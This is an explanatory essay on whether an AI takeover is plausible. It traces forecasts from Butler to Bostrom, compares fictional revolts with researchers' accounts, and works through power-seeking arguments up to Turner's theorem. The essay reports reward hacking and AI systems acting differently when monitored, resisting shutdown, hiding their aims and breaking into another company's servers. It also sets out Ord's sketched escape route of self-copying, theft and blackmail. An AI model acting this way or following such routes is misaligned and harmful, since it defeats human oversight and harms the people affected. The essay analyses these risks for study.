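# Is a Real Machine Uprising Plausible? The Evidence, and How It Differs from Fiction

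## What a machine uprising would be and who has forecast one

A machine uprising is a revolt in which machines turn against the people who made or use them. So far it has happened only in fiction, as in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot". People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a broader possibility called AI takeover, in which AI systems, by force or other means, gain control over humanity's future that people cannot take back. Experts disagree about whether this could happen. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

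Governments more often talk about "loss of control", a term with no settled definition. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for cases where at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. A trading program that nobody could stop for a week would fit that description, even though it would not determine humanity's future. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, grades such events by severity. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures do not work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually.

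A takeover would not need robots, because people could do all the physical work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which a program sends copies of its code to governments that have little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. A takeover would not need hatred either. The paper quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill, drowning the ants without bearing them any malice.

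Whether consciousness matters is more contested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that can tell when people are monitoring it and changes its behaviour accordingly. Such a system could be dangerous whether or not it has any inner experience. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that consciousness still matters, because an AI with good grounds to believe itself non-conscious would have less reason to care about its own shutdown. The paper grants that problems of alignment (getting a system's aims to match what people intend) would remain. For example, a system might resist shutdown even with no concern for itself, because shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

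### How training can produce the wrong aims

Most of the current debate is about language models. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and a very large amount of text, which includes fiction and writing about AI. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. A training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. This first and largest stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any text but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

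Developers make the model useful with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the "reward" because it determines which behaviour the training reinforces, and the model doesn't have to enjoy it.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Typically, a language model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for the next step. Computer Weekly, in its coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, noted that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before something fails.

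A system is misaligned when it acts on aims that differ from what its developers or users intended. This can happen when the reward is a poor proxy for the real goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it found that it could collect more by going in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, than by racing to the finish. This is usually called reward hacking, though Hadshar calls it "specification gaming". It has also happened in healthcare, where a screening system learned to predict patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the system rated Black patients as less sick than white patients, even when they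 had more chronic illness.

A system can also go wrong when the reward is fine. Researchers trained an agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still headed for the corner. Getting the cheese and going to the upper right had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour the first over the second. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Hadshar cautions that the difference between training and test was crude, and that observers could see only what the agent did, not whether it had a goal at all. Still, the example shows why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good aims.

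### Forecasts from Butler to Bostrom

The idea that machines might end up in charge is much older than this technology. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler compared the development of machines to evolution, with usefulness to people in the role of natural selection. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals or plants had ever developed. He concluded that humans were building their own successors and that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time".

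In Butler's letter, people become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, without any revolt. The machines treat people kindly because they need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler then demands, in a tone that is hard to take entirely seriously, that people destroy every machine immediately, and adds that if they cannot, their servitude has already begun. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later worked the letter into the novel *Erewhon* (1872).

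Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he gave no date.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument holds only if the gains do not shrink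 too quickly. If each round of redesign added half as much as the round before, all the rounds together would add only twice as much as the first. *All quotes from Irving John Good*, a collection on organism.earth, includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good was an optimist at first. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers tend to leave out the opening claim of Good's paper, that human survival depends on building the machine early. They also tend to omit its proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1998 Good had become a pessimist, writing in a biographical note for an award that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it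 impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, brought the idea to a wide British audience with *March of the Machines* (1997). In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book, Warwick argues that humans dominate the earth through intelligence, not strength or speed, and that machines will dominate because they will become more intelligent than humans. Switching them off may not be an option, he adds, since a country that switched off an intelligent defence network would be open to attack. Christopher's *Kevin Warwick* records that when an interviewer asked for evidence, Warwick repeated this argument. Warwick also doubted that the machines would be kind, and The Independent reported him telling a meeting that people cannot count on generosity from intelligent robots when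 they show none to less intelligent creatures. Butler had made the same comparison but concluded that machines would treat humans kindly.

*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, points out that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it close to a tautology that the more intelligent party will win. Andrew's second objection is even stronger. A breakaway group of machines would face people working with all the machines that remained loyal, rather than an unaided human brain, which makes a takeover look less likely. The publisher's blurb predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which was badly wrong, and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years, a period that ends in 2047.

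The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the forecast its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's (2015) review, the book's three parts cover how AI systems that vastly exceed people in nearly all areas might come about, what dangers would follow, and what to do about them. Bostrom predicts that if people build such a system before they know how to control it, catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. He argues that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal, including one worthless to humans, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Warwick had placed the danger in machines that acquire a goal of self-preservation, but Bostrom argues that this goal follows from a system's other goals, so nobody has to build it in.

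These five were not independent sources, since Turing was citing Butler and Good had worked with Turing. They offer a series of arguments, which improved over time.

### Three questions

A takeover requires three things. Machines would have to seek control, they would have to be able to get it, and people would have to fail to stop them. If S, C and F stand for those three conditions, then

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(S) \times P(C \mid S) \times P(F \mid S, C)$$

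where each later term is the probability of that condition given the earlier ones. Someone who puts each term at 50% gets 12.5%, and someone who puts each at 90% gets about 73%. The conditions are not independent, which is why the formula has to be conditional. A system able to take control, for instance, would probably also be good at hiding the attempt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates the first two questions, treating capability as insufficient for loss of control unless a system also has a propensity to use it. Someone could also create that propensity deliberately by instructing a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems deserve more freedom.

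In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are most confident that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems that can outsmart humans and whose combined abilities dwarf humanity's. They say these systems may prefer a world they fully control if their goals are not aligned with human interests. They also argue that human oversight breaks down once people can no longer notice or understand bad behaviour. An uprising requires the capability, the motive and the failure of oversight, so a sceptic needs to rule out only one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disputes the motive, arguing that nobody has any reason to build machines with a drive for self-preservation. The psychologist Steven Pinker relies more on oversight, trusting the safety culture of engineers to prevent such an accident.

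Answering yes to all three questions would not settle how bad the result would be. In Hadshar's account, a separate claim is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the destruction of humanity's potential. This claim also needs an argument, since humans could be disempowered but well fed, like the domestic humans Butler described.

### Evidence about something that has never happened

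There are no past machine takeovers from which to calculate a rate. The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a reason not to dismiss the threat outright, but it doesn't show that the threat is likely.

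The remaining evidence is indirect, and an observation counts only if one side had more reason to expect it than the other. We learn very little from the fact that no machine has taken over yet, because few believers expected the systems of 2015 or 2020 to try. A chatbot's stated desire for power is also weak evidence, since the chatbot may be imitating its training text. If an agent in real use took access it had been told not to take, without being prompted to, that would be direct evidence on the first question. So would a long record of highly capable agents leaving such chances alone. Measured abilities are evidence on the second question, and the record of how people handle warnings and accidents is evidence on the third.

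Hadshar, then at the research group AI Impacts, reviewed the evidence as of October 2023, using published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers. Reward hacking had strong support, with more than 70 cases in one database, though none was catastrophic. Goal misgeneralization remained speculative, and every example came from a demonstration. Power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep resources or influence beyond what a task requires, had strong theoretical support, including proofs that for most reward functions in certain mathematical models, the best policy keeps many options open. But Hadshar knew of no convincing real-world case. This last finding is the most out of date, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

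The interviews show how much of the case rested on theory. One researcher, Victoria Krakovna, gave conceptual arguments perhaps 60% of the weight and examples 40%, but admitted that these figures were more or less guesses. Another said the best objection they had heard from clever critics was that anyone who accepts such arguments would also have to believe many other people who say crazy-sounding things. This interviewee agreed with the critics that conceptual arguments are a weaker form of evidence. Hadshar acknowledges interviewing no sceptics.

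Hadshar concluded that it is hard to justify extreme confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Hadshar considered the failure to rule the risk out a cause for serious concern in itself. But the conclusion is modest enough that people who put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and at 50% could both accept it.

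## How revolts in fiction differ from what researchers fear

Many people first meet the idea of a machine takeover in a film or a novel, and critics often say that the fear of AI comes from fiction too. The strength of that criticism depends on how closely the stories resemble what researchers fear. Six works cover most of the range of machine revolts in fiction.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory mass-produces artificial workers out of synthetic flesh. They are called robots, from *robota*, a Czech word for the forced labour of serfs. The robots grow more capable, turn on their masters and kill almost everyone, and the secret of making more robots is lost in the process. The robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) never rebel. Their directive is to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm, so they manoeuvre people into giving up every activity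 that carries a small chance of injury, and use medicine to make them happy about it.

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. When HAL discovers that the astronauts may disconnect it, it concludes that they are endangering the mission and kills all but one of them. The survivor shuts it down. In the 1970 film of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Colossus, an American defence computer built to prevent war, joins up with its Soviet counterpart. Together they keep the peace by threatening to use their missiles on anyone who disobeys. Colossus's makers secretly try to regain control, but it watches them and then kills enough people to end the resistance.

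Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity and then fights the survivors for about three decades. When it is losing, it sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of the human leader. *The Matrix* (1999) takes place long after a war that the machines won. The machines keep humans in pods, draw power from their bodies, and use a simulated world to control them.

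People who worry about AI tend to dislike comparisons with such films, especially *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper, on a podcast in 2021, called it ridiculous to imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and then arrive with guns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. His remark is in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), an interview transcript from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded.

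The pseudonymous essayist skluug disagrees with Piper and Yudkowsky and argues that a revolt is both a plausible story and a real concern because people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and that may not share their goals. Yglesias (2022) agrees with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, but says the relevant part of the film is Skynet and its nuclear war, which happens mostly offscreen, rather than the android with the shotgun.

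The stories and the researchers' accounts compare as follows.

| Point | In the six stories | In researchers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Resentment (*R.U.R.*), a mission (*2001*), self-defence (*The Terminator*), obedience (*Colossus*, *With Folded Hands*) | Some other goal, with people in the way |
| What sets it off | An awakening, a threatened shutdown or a badly chosen order | Wrong aims from training, plus enough ability to act on them |
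| Body | Usually robots, though HAL has a ship and Colossus has missiles | Unnecessary, since people can do the physical work |
| How evenly matched | Even enough for a fight in *The Terminator*, hopeless in *Colossus* | Very uneven if the AI is a superintelligence, otherwise open |
| Length | From one voyage to decades of war | From almost no time to a slow slide over years |
| Winner | Machines in about half, people in *2001* and *The Terminator* | The AI, because "takeover" means a successful attempt |

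### What the machine wants

Piper's complaint about loathing does not fit *The Terminator*, in which a resistance fighter explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat, not only those on the other side. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down. It then fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Nobody in either scene mentions hatred. HAL has nothing against the astronauts either, and Colossus is carrying out its assigned task.

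Hateful machines do exist in fiction. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), keeps the last five humans alive in order to torture them, and a machine character in *The Matrix* angrily compares humanity to a plague. Skluug rightly suspects that critics of *The Terminator* have mixed it up with *The Matrix*.

Stephen Hawking made his anthill comparison in reply to the same complaint. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. A teacher of AI told Hawking about regularly having "The Terminator Conversation" with students and assuring them that software has no motives or evil morality and merely optimizes, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. The teacher offered this absence of malice as a reason to worry less. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the danger, but he was not reassured, because he thought the real risk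 was competence, not malice, as with the engineers who flood the anthill.

The comparison leaves out that people design AI systems and can test them before use, whereas the ants did not design the engineers. So the anthill shows that great harm needs no malice, but it doesn't show how likely people are to build something that treats them as ants. According to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), Hawking repeats the anthill passage in his last book but also warns of a danger familiar from the films, that AI could develop "a will of its own".

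Skluug goes further and calls the plot of *The Terminator* a case of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown. This credits the film with more than it shows. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, stresses that a system that maximizes reward would have a reason to avoid shutdown without any fear, resentment or urge to survive, because it would get less reward if it were off. In the two *Terminator* scenes, nobody says what goal Skynet's survival would serve. Yglesias writes that Skynet cannot achieve its goals if it is dead, but the characters don't give that reason. What they say fits Kevin Warwick's idea of a machine with its own drive for self-preservation at least as well. HAL is a much better example, since it kills to protect a mission that people gave it.

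Resentment of slavery, the robots' motive in *R.U.R.*, plays almost no part in most accounts of AI risk. The physicist David Deutsch comes closest to it, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would be a person. In his view, programming it to obey would be slavery and would invite disaster, because "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". If Deutsch is right, rules that make a machine incapable of disobeying are part of the danger, contrary to what much safety research assumes.

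But Deutsch's conclusion that an AGI would be a person rests partly on his definition, under which a program that lacked any of a person's mental abilities would not count as an AGI. A machine could fall short of that standard and still be very dangerous. In the MIRI interview, the host, Harris, summarized Deutsch's related view that whatever AI people build will by definition be an extension of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that no definition can settle what a computer system does when someone switches it on, because that is an empirical question.

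Some critics think the motive researchers describe is also fiction. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that people who imagine AI turning on humanity in pursuit of its goals are projecting onto it the values of startup founders, who want growth at all costs. He may well be right about why the idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but that would not make it false, and the reasoning about shutdown and reward does not involve ambition. His suspicion is still a good reason to examine that reasoning closely.

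### What sets it off

In *Terminator 2*, the turning point comes when Skynet becomes self-aware, at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, 1997. Deutsch's essay cites Skynet as an example of a philosophical misconception. He argues that programmers could easily give a computer self-awareness in the behavioural sense, such as the ability to use a mirror to work out facts about itself. As far as he knew, nobody had bothered, presumably because the ability is trivial and fairly useless. In his view, an AGI would be self-aware only because it could be aware of every kind of thing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, says in Stone's article that an AI does not need self-awareness to threaten humanity's existence.

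A system that can tell when people are monitoring it can change its behaviour, so "fairly useless" is too strong. Still, this would be information like any other, and acquiring it would not give a machine new aims. The plot of *Terminator 2* would also barely change if Skynet never became self-aware. If its operators had panicked only because it was learning too fast, they would still have tried to shut it down.

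Yudkowsky's objection is strongest on the question of where a machine's aims come from. He said in the MIRI interview that nobody sensible on his side thinks processors will spontaneously acquire a desire to hurt people, because "everything here is supposed to be cause and effect". In his own account, the cause is training that misses its target, much as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes and ended up with creatures that pursue hundreds of other things. He expects the same to happen with machines. The only explanation in the first *Terminator* film is that the machine "got smart". Skluug defends Skynet's motive as self-defence, but that does not explain how the machine came to have any aims at all.

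*Colossus* and *With Folded Hands* do give a cause, which is a bad order. Yudkowsky credits Isaac Asimov with making this kind of story popular. Earlier writers had mostly treated robots as menaces or objects of pity, whereas Asimov's robots are devices that go wrong because they follow rules. The first of his Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. The second requires it to obey humans. Yudkowsky points out that a robot applying the first law strictly would never obey anyone, because there is always a tiny chance that its inaction elsewhere will allow an injury. *With Folded Hands* shows what happens when robots apply a similar rule strictly.

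But Yudkowsky thinks that wording the order better would not solve the problem. He proposes the morally neutral task of putting two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells, on a plate. A very capable system might still prevent anyone from switching it off, or build fortresses around the plate, to make success slightly more likely. He thinks at least 90% of the problem is getting a system to do even this much safely, though the percentage is a guess. The example separates the problem of control from the problem of agreeing on what is good.

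In a longer extract from the same book, reposted online as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord answers the common joke that a literal-minded machine would have to be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted this. Ord replies that the machine would see it, but researchers do not yet know how to build a system that responds by changing its own goals to match people's instead of working around the people. *Colossus* is similar in that the machine uses terrible means to reach a harmless end, but its makers' mistake was in what they asked for, whereas in Ord's account the makers could ask for the right thing and still get a machine with a different goal.

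The stories also tend to have a moment when everyone can tell that something has gone wrong, as when Skynet's operators notice and try to shut it down. Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent system to hide its aims until people could no longer resist, because it could predict that they would try to shut it down. Bengio doubts that there will be a clear threshold even in ability, because AI improves so unevenly. So Yudkowsky is right about the trigger, and the films are misleading about it.

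### Whether it needs a body

Ord blames Hollywood and the media for the belief that a takeover requires robots. An AI without robots can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he argues that these are exactly what it would need. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained absolute control over large parts of the world by using words to get millions of others to fight for them, not through unusual physical strength.

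In the route Ord then sketches, the system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, so that deleting the original achieves nothing. It takes over millions more machines, which give it computing power and access to their owners' bank accounts. With stolen money, blackmail or propaganda, it acquires human helpers. At this stage it is like a large criminal organization that nobody can arrest. Ord lists several ways it could go from there to control of the world, including new weapons, self-improvement and the manipulation of political leaders.

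As Ord says, criminals have already done everything in the early steps, and the last step is more speculative. In 2020 he added that no existing AI system could do any of this. That is no longer true of break-ins, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face in 2026. The three conquerors are weaker evidence than they look, because vast numbers of people have tried to talk their way to power and Ord picked three who succeeded. Their followers also knew they were following a human being. The examples do show that physical strength did not limit how much power the conquerors could gain.

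In the MIRI interview, Yudkowsky describes testing whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out of a sealed computer. Two people had told him, at different times, that they could always refuse. He played the AI in a text chat and each of them played the guard, who was promised $10 or $20 for holding out. Both let him out. The participants agreed never to reveal what he had said, so nobody can check how he did it. A role-play with two volunteers is not much of a security test, but it does show that both were wrong to be confident that they could not be persuaded.

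Fiction relies on robots less than Ord suggests. HAL works through the ship's own equipment. Colossus rules by missile, and so does Skynet at first. People gave all three their power. In *Terminator 2*, for example, the military removes human decisions from strategic defence before anything goes wrong. The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, object that a language model is very unlikely to find American nuclear launch codes in its training text. They are surely right, but Skynet didn't need to find the codes because the military had already given it control. An AI that a government had connected to its weapons could likewise skip most of the steps in Ord's sketch.

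Both sides are partly right about robot bodies. Skynet could have started its war without androids, but androids get nearly all the screen time. A commenter argued that the films teach viewers to fear robot soldiers, when the danger lies in intelligence itself. In *Followup on Terminator*, skluug concedes that failing to address the films' focus on androids was the most glaring hole in the original essay.

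### Even fights, long wars and human victories

The same commenter made the best objection to the comparison, which is that there will be no robot war because people would lose to a superintelligence at once. Skluug had already admitted that *The Terminator* shows a roughly fair fight, in which the machines never do anything especially clever, because there would be no film if the humans stood no chance. Skluug concludes that the real danger is like *The Terminator*, but worse.

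Bostrom had named this pattern "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. Hardly any films show humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch. He suggests correcting for the bias by giving more weight to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

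A plot also has to be specific, and every specific detail costs probability. If a story depends on ten independent details, each of which is as likely as not, the chance that all of them come true is

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. So any particular film is almost certain to be wrong as a forecast. The general claim that AI could take control contains far fewer details, and its probability could be high or low whatever happens to the film's.

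It is less clear whether the correction should raise or lower concern overall. Bostrom thought it might raise estimates of the total probability of human extinction and similar disasters, because people have been neglecting the dull ones. Agar and Vilaça conclude nearly the opposite. They call Skynet a "charismatic" threat, meaning that its appeal as a story makes people worry more than the evidence warrants, and they fear that it takes attention from climate change. But they explicitly decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate they cannot show that people worry about it too much. Bostrom's argument is also incomplete, because he assumes that fiction shapes intuitions about the future but doesn't measure by how much.

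Good-story bias can also affect the researchers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues through parables and devotes one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI, "Sable". A story can fairly illustrate that a route exists, which is all Ord wanted from his sketch. But a brilliant machine defeating humanity in a day makes a better story than a slow slide in which people hand over one decision after another, or a future in which AI causes a series of ordinary accidents that people clean up. By Bostrom's test, the two boring scenarios deserve more weight than they would otherwise get.

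Yudkowsky expects a one-sided contest because nobody can foresee what something much cleverer will try. In the MIRI interview, he says that someone from the Middle Ages could look at the design for an air conditioner and still not know that it would cool a room, because it relies on physical laws they have never heard of. This argument is persuasive if the machine is as far ahead of people as modern engineers are of medieval ones, but it has little bearing on a machine that is somewhat better than people at some things. Alex Andrew's old objection to Warwick, that people would fight back with the help of all the machines that had stayed loyal, applies to that kind of opponent. A Lawfare review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

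Not all researchers expect a takeover to be quick. Skluug cites a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems that seek influence bring about a breakdown of society. Dylan Matthews presented it in Vox under a headline saying that an AI disaster would *not* look like *The Terminator*, and took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano later said this interpretation was mistaken and that he had meant to include control of the military. Such a takeover might involve plenty of physical force. The critics are therefore right about the even match and the long war if the AI is a superintelligence that appears suddenly, but their case is much weaker if it isn't.

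Fictional revolts end in different ways, and the usual complaint about happy endings fits only some of them, such as *2001* and *The Terminator*. The robots of *R.U.R.* outlive nearly all the humans, while Colossus and Williamson's robots stay in charge. The sequels to *The Matrix* end in a truce. Researchers' scenarios vary less, partly because an attempt that people defeated would not, by definition, count as a takeover.

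*With Folded Hands* is arguably the closest of the six to what researchers fear, and it contains no battle. The robots keep everyone alive, but people permanently lose control. Ord mentions the story as an example of what might result from a flawed attempt to give an AI human values. He calls such outcomes something of a best case because the developers were at least trying, and some developers will care more about winning wars or making money. *The Terminator*, in which the machines want everyone dead, would not prepare anyone to recognize Williamson's robots as a threat.

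### Other comparisons

According to skluug's follow-up, Piper said on the podcast that the tobacco company Philip Morris was a better comparison than *The Terminator*. The comparison suits the developers, who may have commercial reasons to keep selling something dangerous, but it doesn't suit the machine, which, unlike a cigarette, might resist being withdrawn from sale. skluug is therefore more convincing on the risk of an AI takeover, as opposed to the many other harms that AI can do.

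The *Terminator* films also get something right that is not among the six points. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, but in the third film they learn that they only delayed Skynet. Yglesias finds this realistic because the American military is in permanent competition with those of Russia and China, and blowing up one laboratory would not end that. I. J. Good had become a pessimist for much the same reason.

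Others would rather avoid most of these comparisons. *Against most AI risk analogies* lists skluug's alongside an engineered virus, a corporation and the summoning of spirits. Any of them can be accurate on one point and badly wrong on another, as *The Terminator* is. The scientist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the argument about rogue machines has distracted people. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. That concern doesn't depend on any of the six plots being plausible. Many people find a rogue AI implausible and, he argues, mistakenly conclude that there is no risk to humanity's existence.

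## Whether advanced machines would seek control

The main argument that machines would seek control does not depend on any film. It starts from the observation that money, access and time help with almost any task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, warned that a system with harmless goals is not necessarily harmless, because advanced systems will try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless people design them carefully. Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2012 paper. In outline, it goes:

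1. People will build capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will be misaligned.
3. Power helps to achieve most goals.
4. So some of these systems will tend to seek power.

The claim that people will build goal-pursuing systems is the least controversial. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out that developers have good reason to turn language models into agents, because systems that carry out complex plans can replace human labour. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions why an intelligent system would need desires, since most technology works without them. But the argument only requires systems that behave as if they had goals, and companies already sell those.

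The claim about misaligned goals rests partly on training failures like the boat that went in circles. It also rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal, so making a system more intelligent does not by itself improve its goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the whole argument in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but even he accepts that some misalignment will occur.

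Bostrom supports the claim about power with a list of instrumental goals, which are worth having because they help achieve something else. They are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Tarsney suggests that most or all of these are forms of power. The standard example for survival comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

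The conclusion describes a tendency, which falls well short of a takeover. To argue that the tendency would lead to a takeover, Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, adds three claims: that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that the problem will grow until all of humanity is powerless, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Most philosophical criticism concerns these steps from tendency to catastrophe. The most popular objection, however, is about where a desire for power could come from.

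### The objection from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They consider the confusion natural, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and reproduce, but they think intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so in their view the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They also point to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Steven Pinker, along with LeCun and Zador, for the suspicion that people worry because they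 imagine machines as human.

This is a good objection to Kevin Warwick's forecast, but it does not answer Omohundro and Bostrom, who do not assume an inborn drive. In Russell's example, the goal of fetching coffee is enough to give a robot a reason to avoid being switched off. Zador and LeCun's remark that intelligence can serve any goal is very close to the orthogonality thesis. They find it reassuring because they expect people to choose the goals, but Bostrom is alarmed because he doubts that people can do so reliably.

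Zador and LeCun's elephant example arguably supports the view that advanced machines would seek control. They report that male elephants, unlike females, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. If so, elephants seek dominance only when it gets them something, which is roughly how Omohundro expects machines to behave.

The objection that machines lack an evolved survival instinct still has some force. An animal with that instinct tries to stay alive even when its survival serves no further purpose. A robot whose only reason to survive is to fetch coffee would let people switch it off once the coffee had arrived, or if another robot could fetch it equally well. The instrumental argument therefore supports a more conditional self-preservation than most films show. It is unclear, though, how far machines will lack the evolved drive, since language models learn from text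 written by people who have it.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues set out to show mathematically that power-seeking can arise without human-like instincts. They used Markov decision processes, the standard models of reinforcement learning. Each has a finite number of situations, called states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies the agent's action in every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward in the long run.

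They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. By this measure, an agent gains power by having money and loses it by being tied up.

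A simple case shows why power-seeking tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final state, such as being shut down, where the agent stays for ever. Behind the second the agent can pick any of k final states. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. We don't know which goal it has, so we treat the reward of each final state as an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. There are k + 1 final states, ties have probability zero, and each state is as likely as any other to be the best. Therefore

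$$P(\text{second door is optimal})=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

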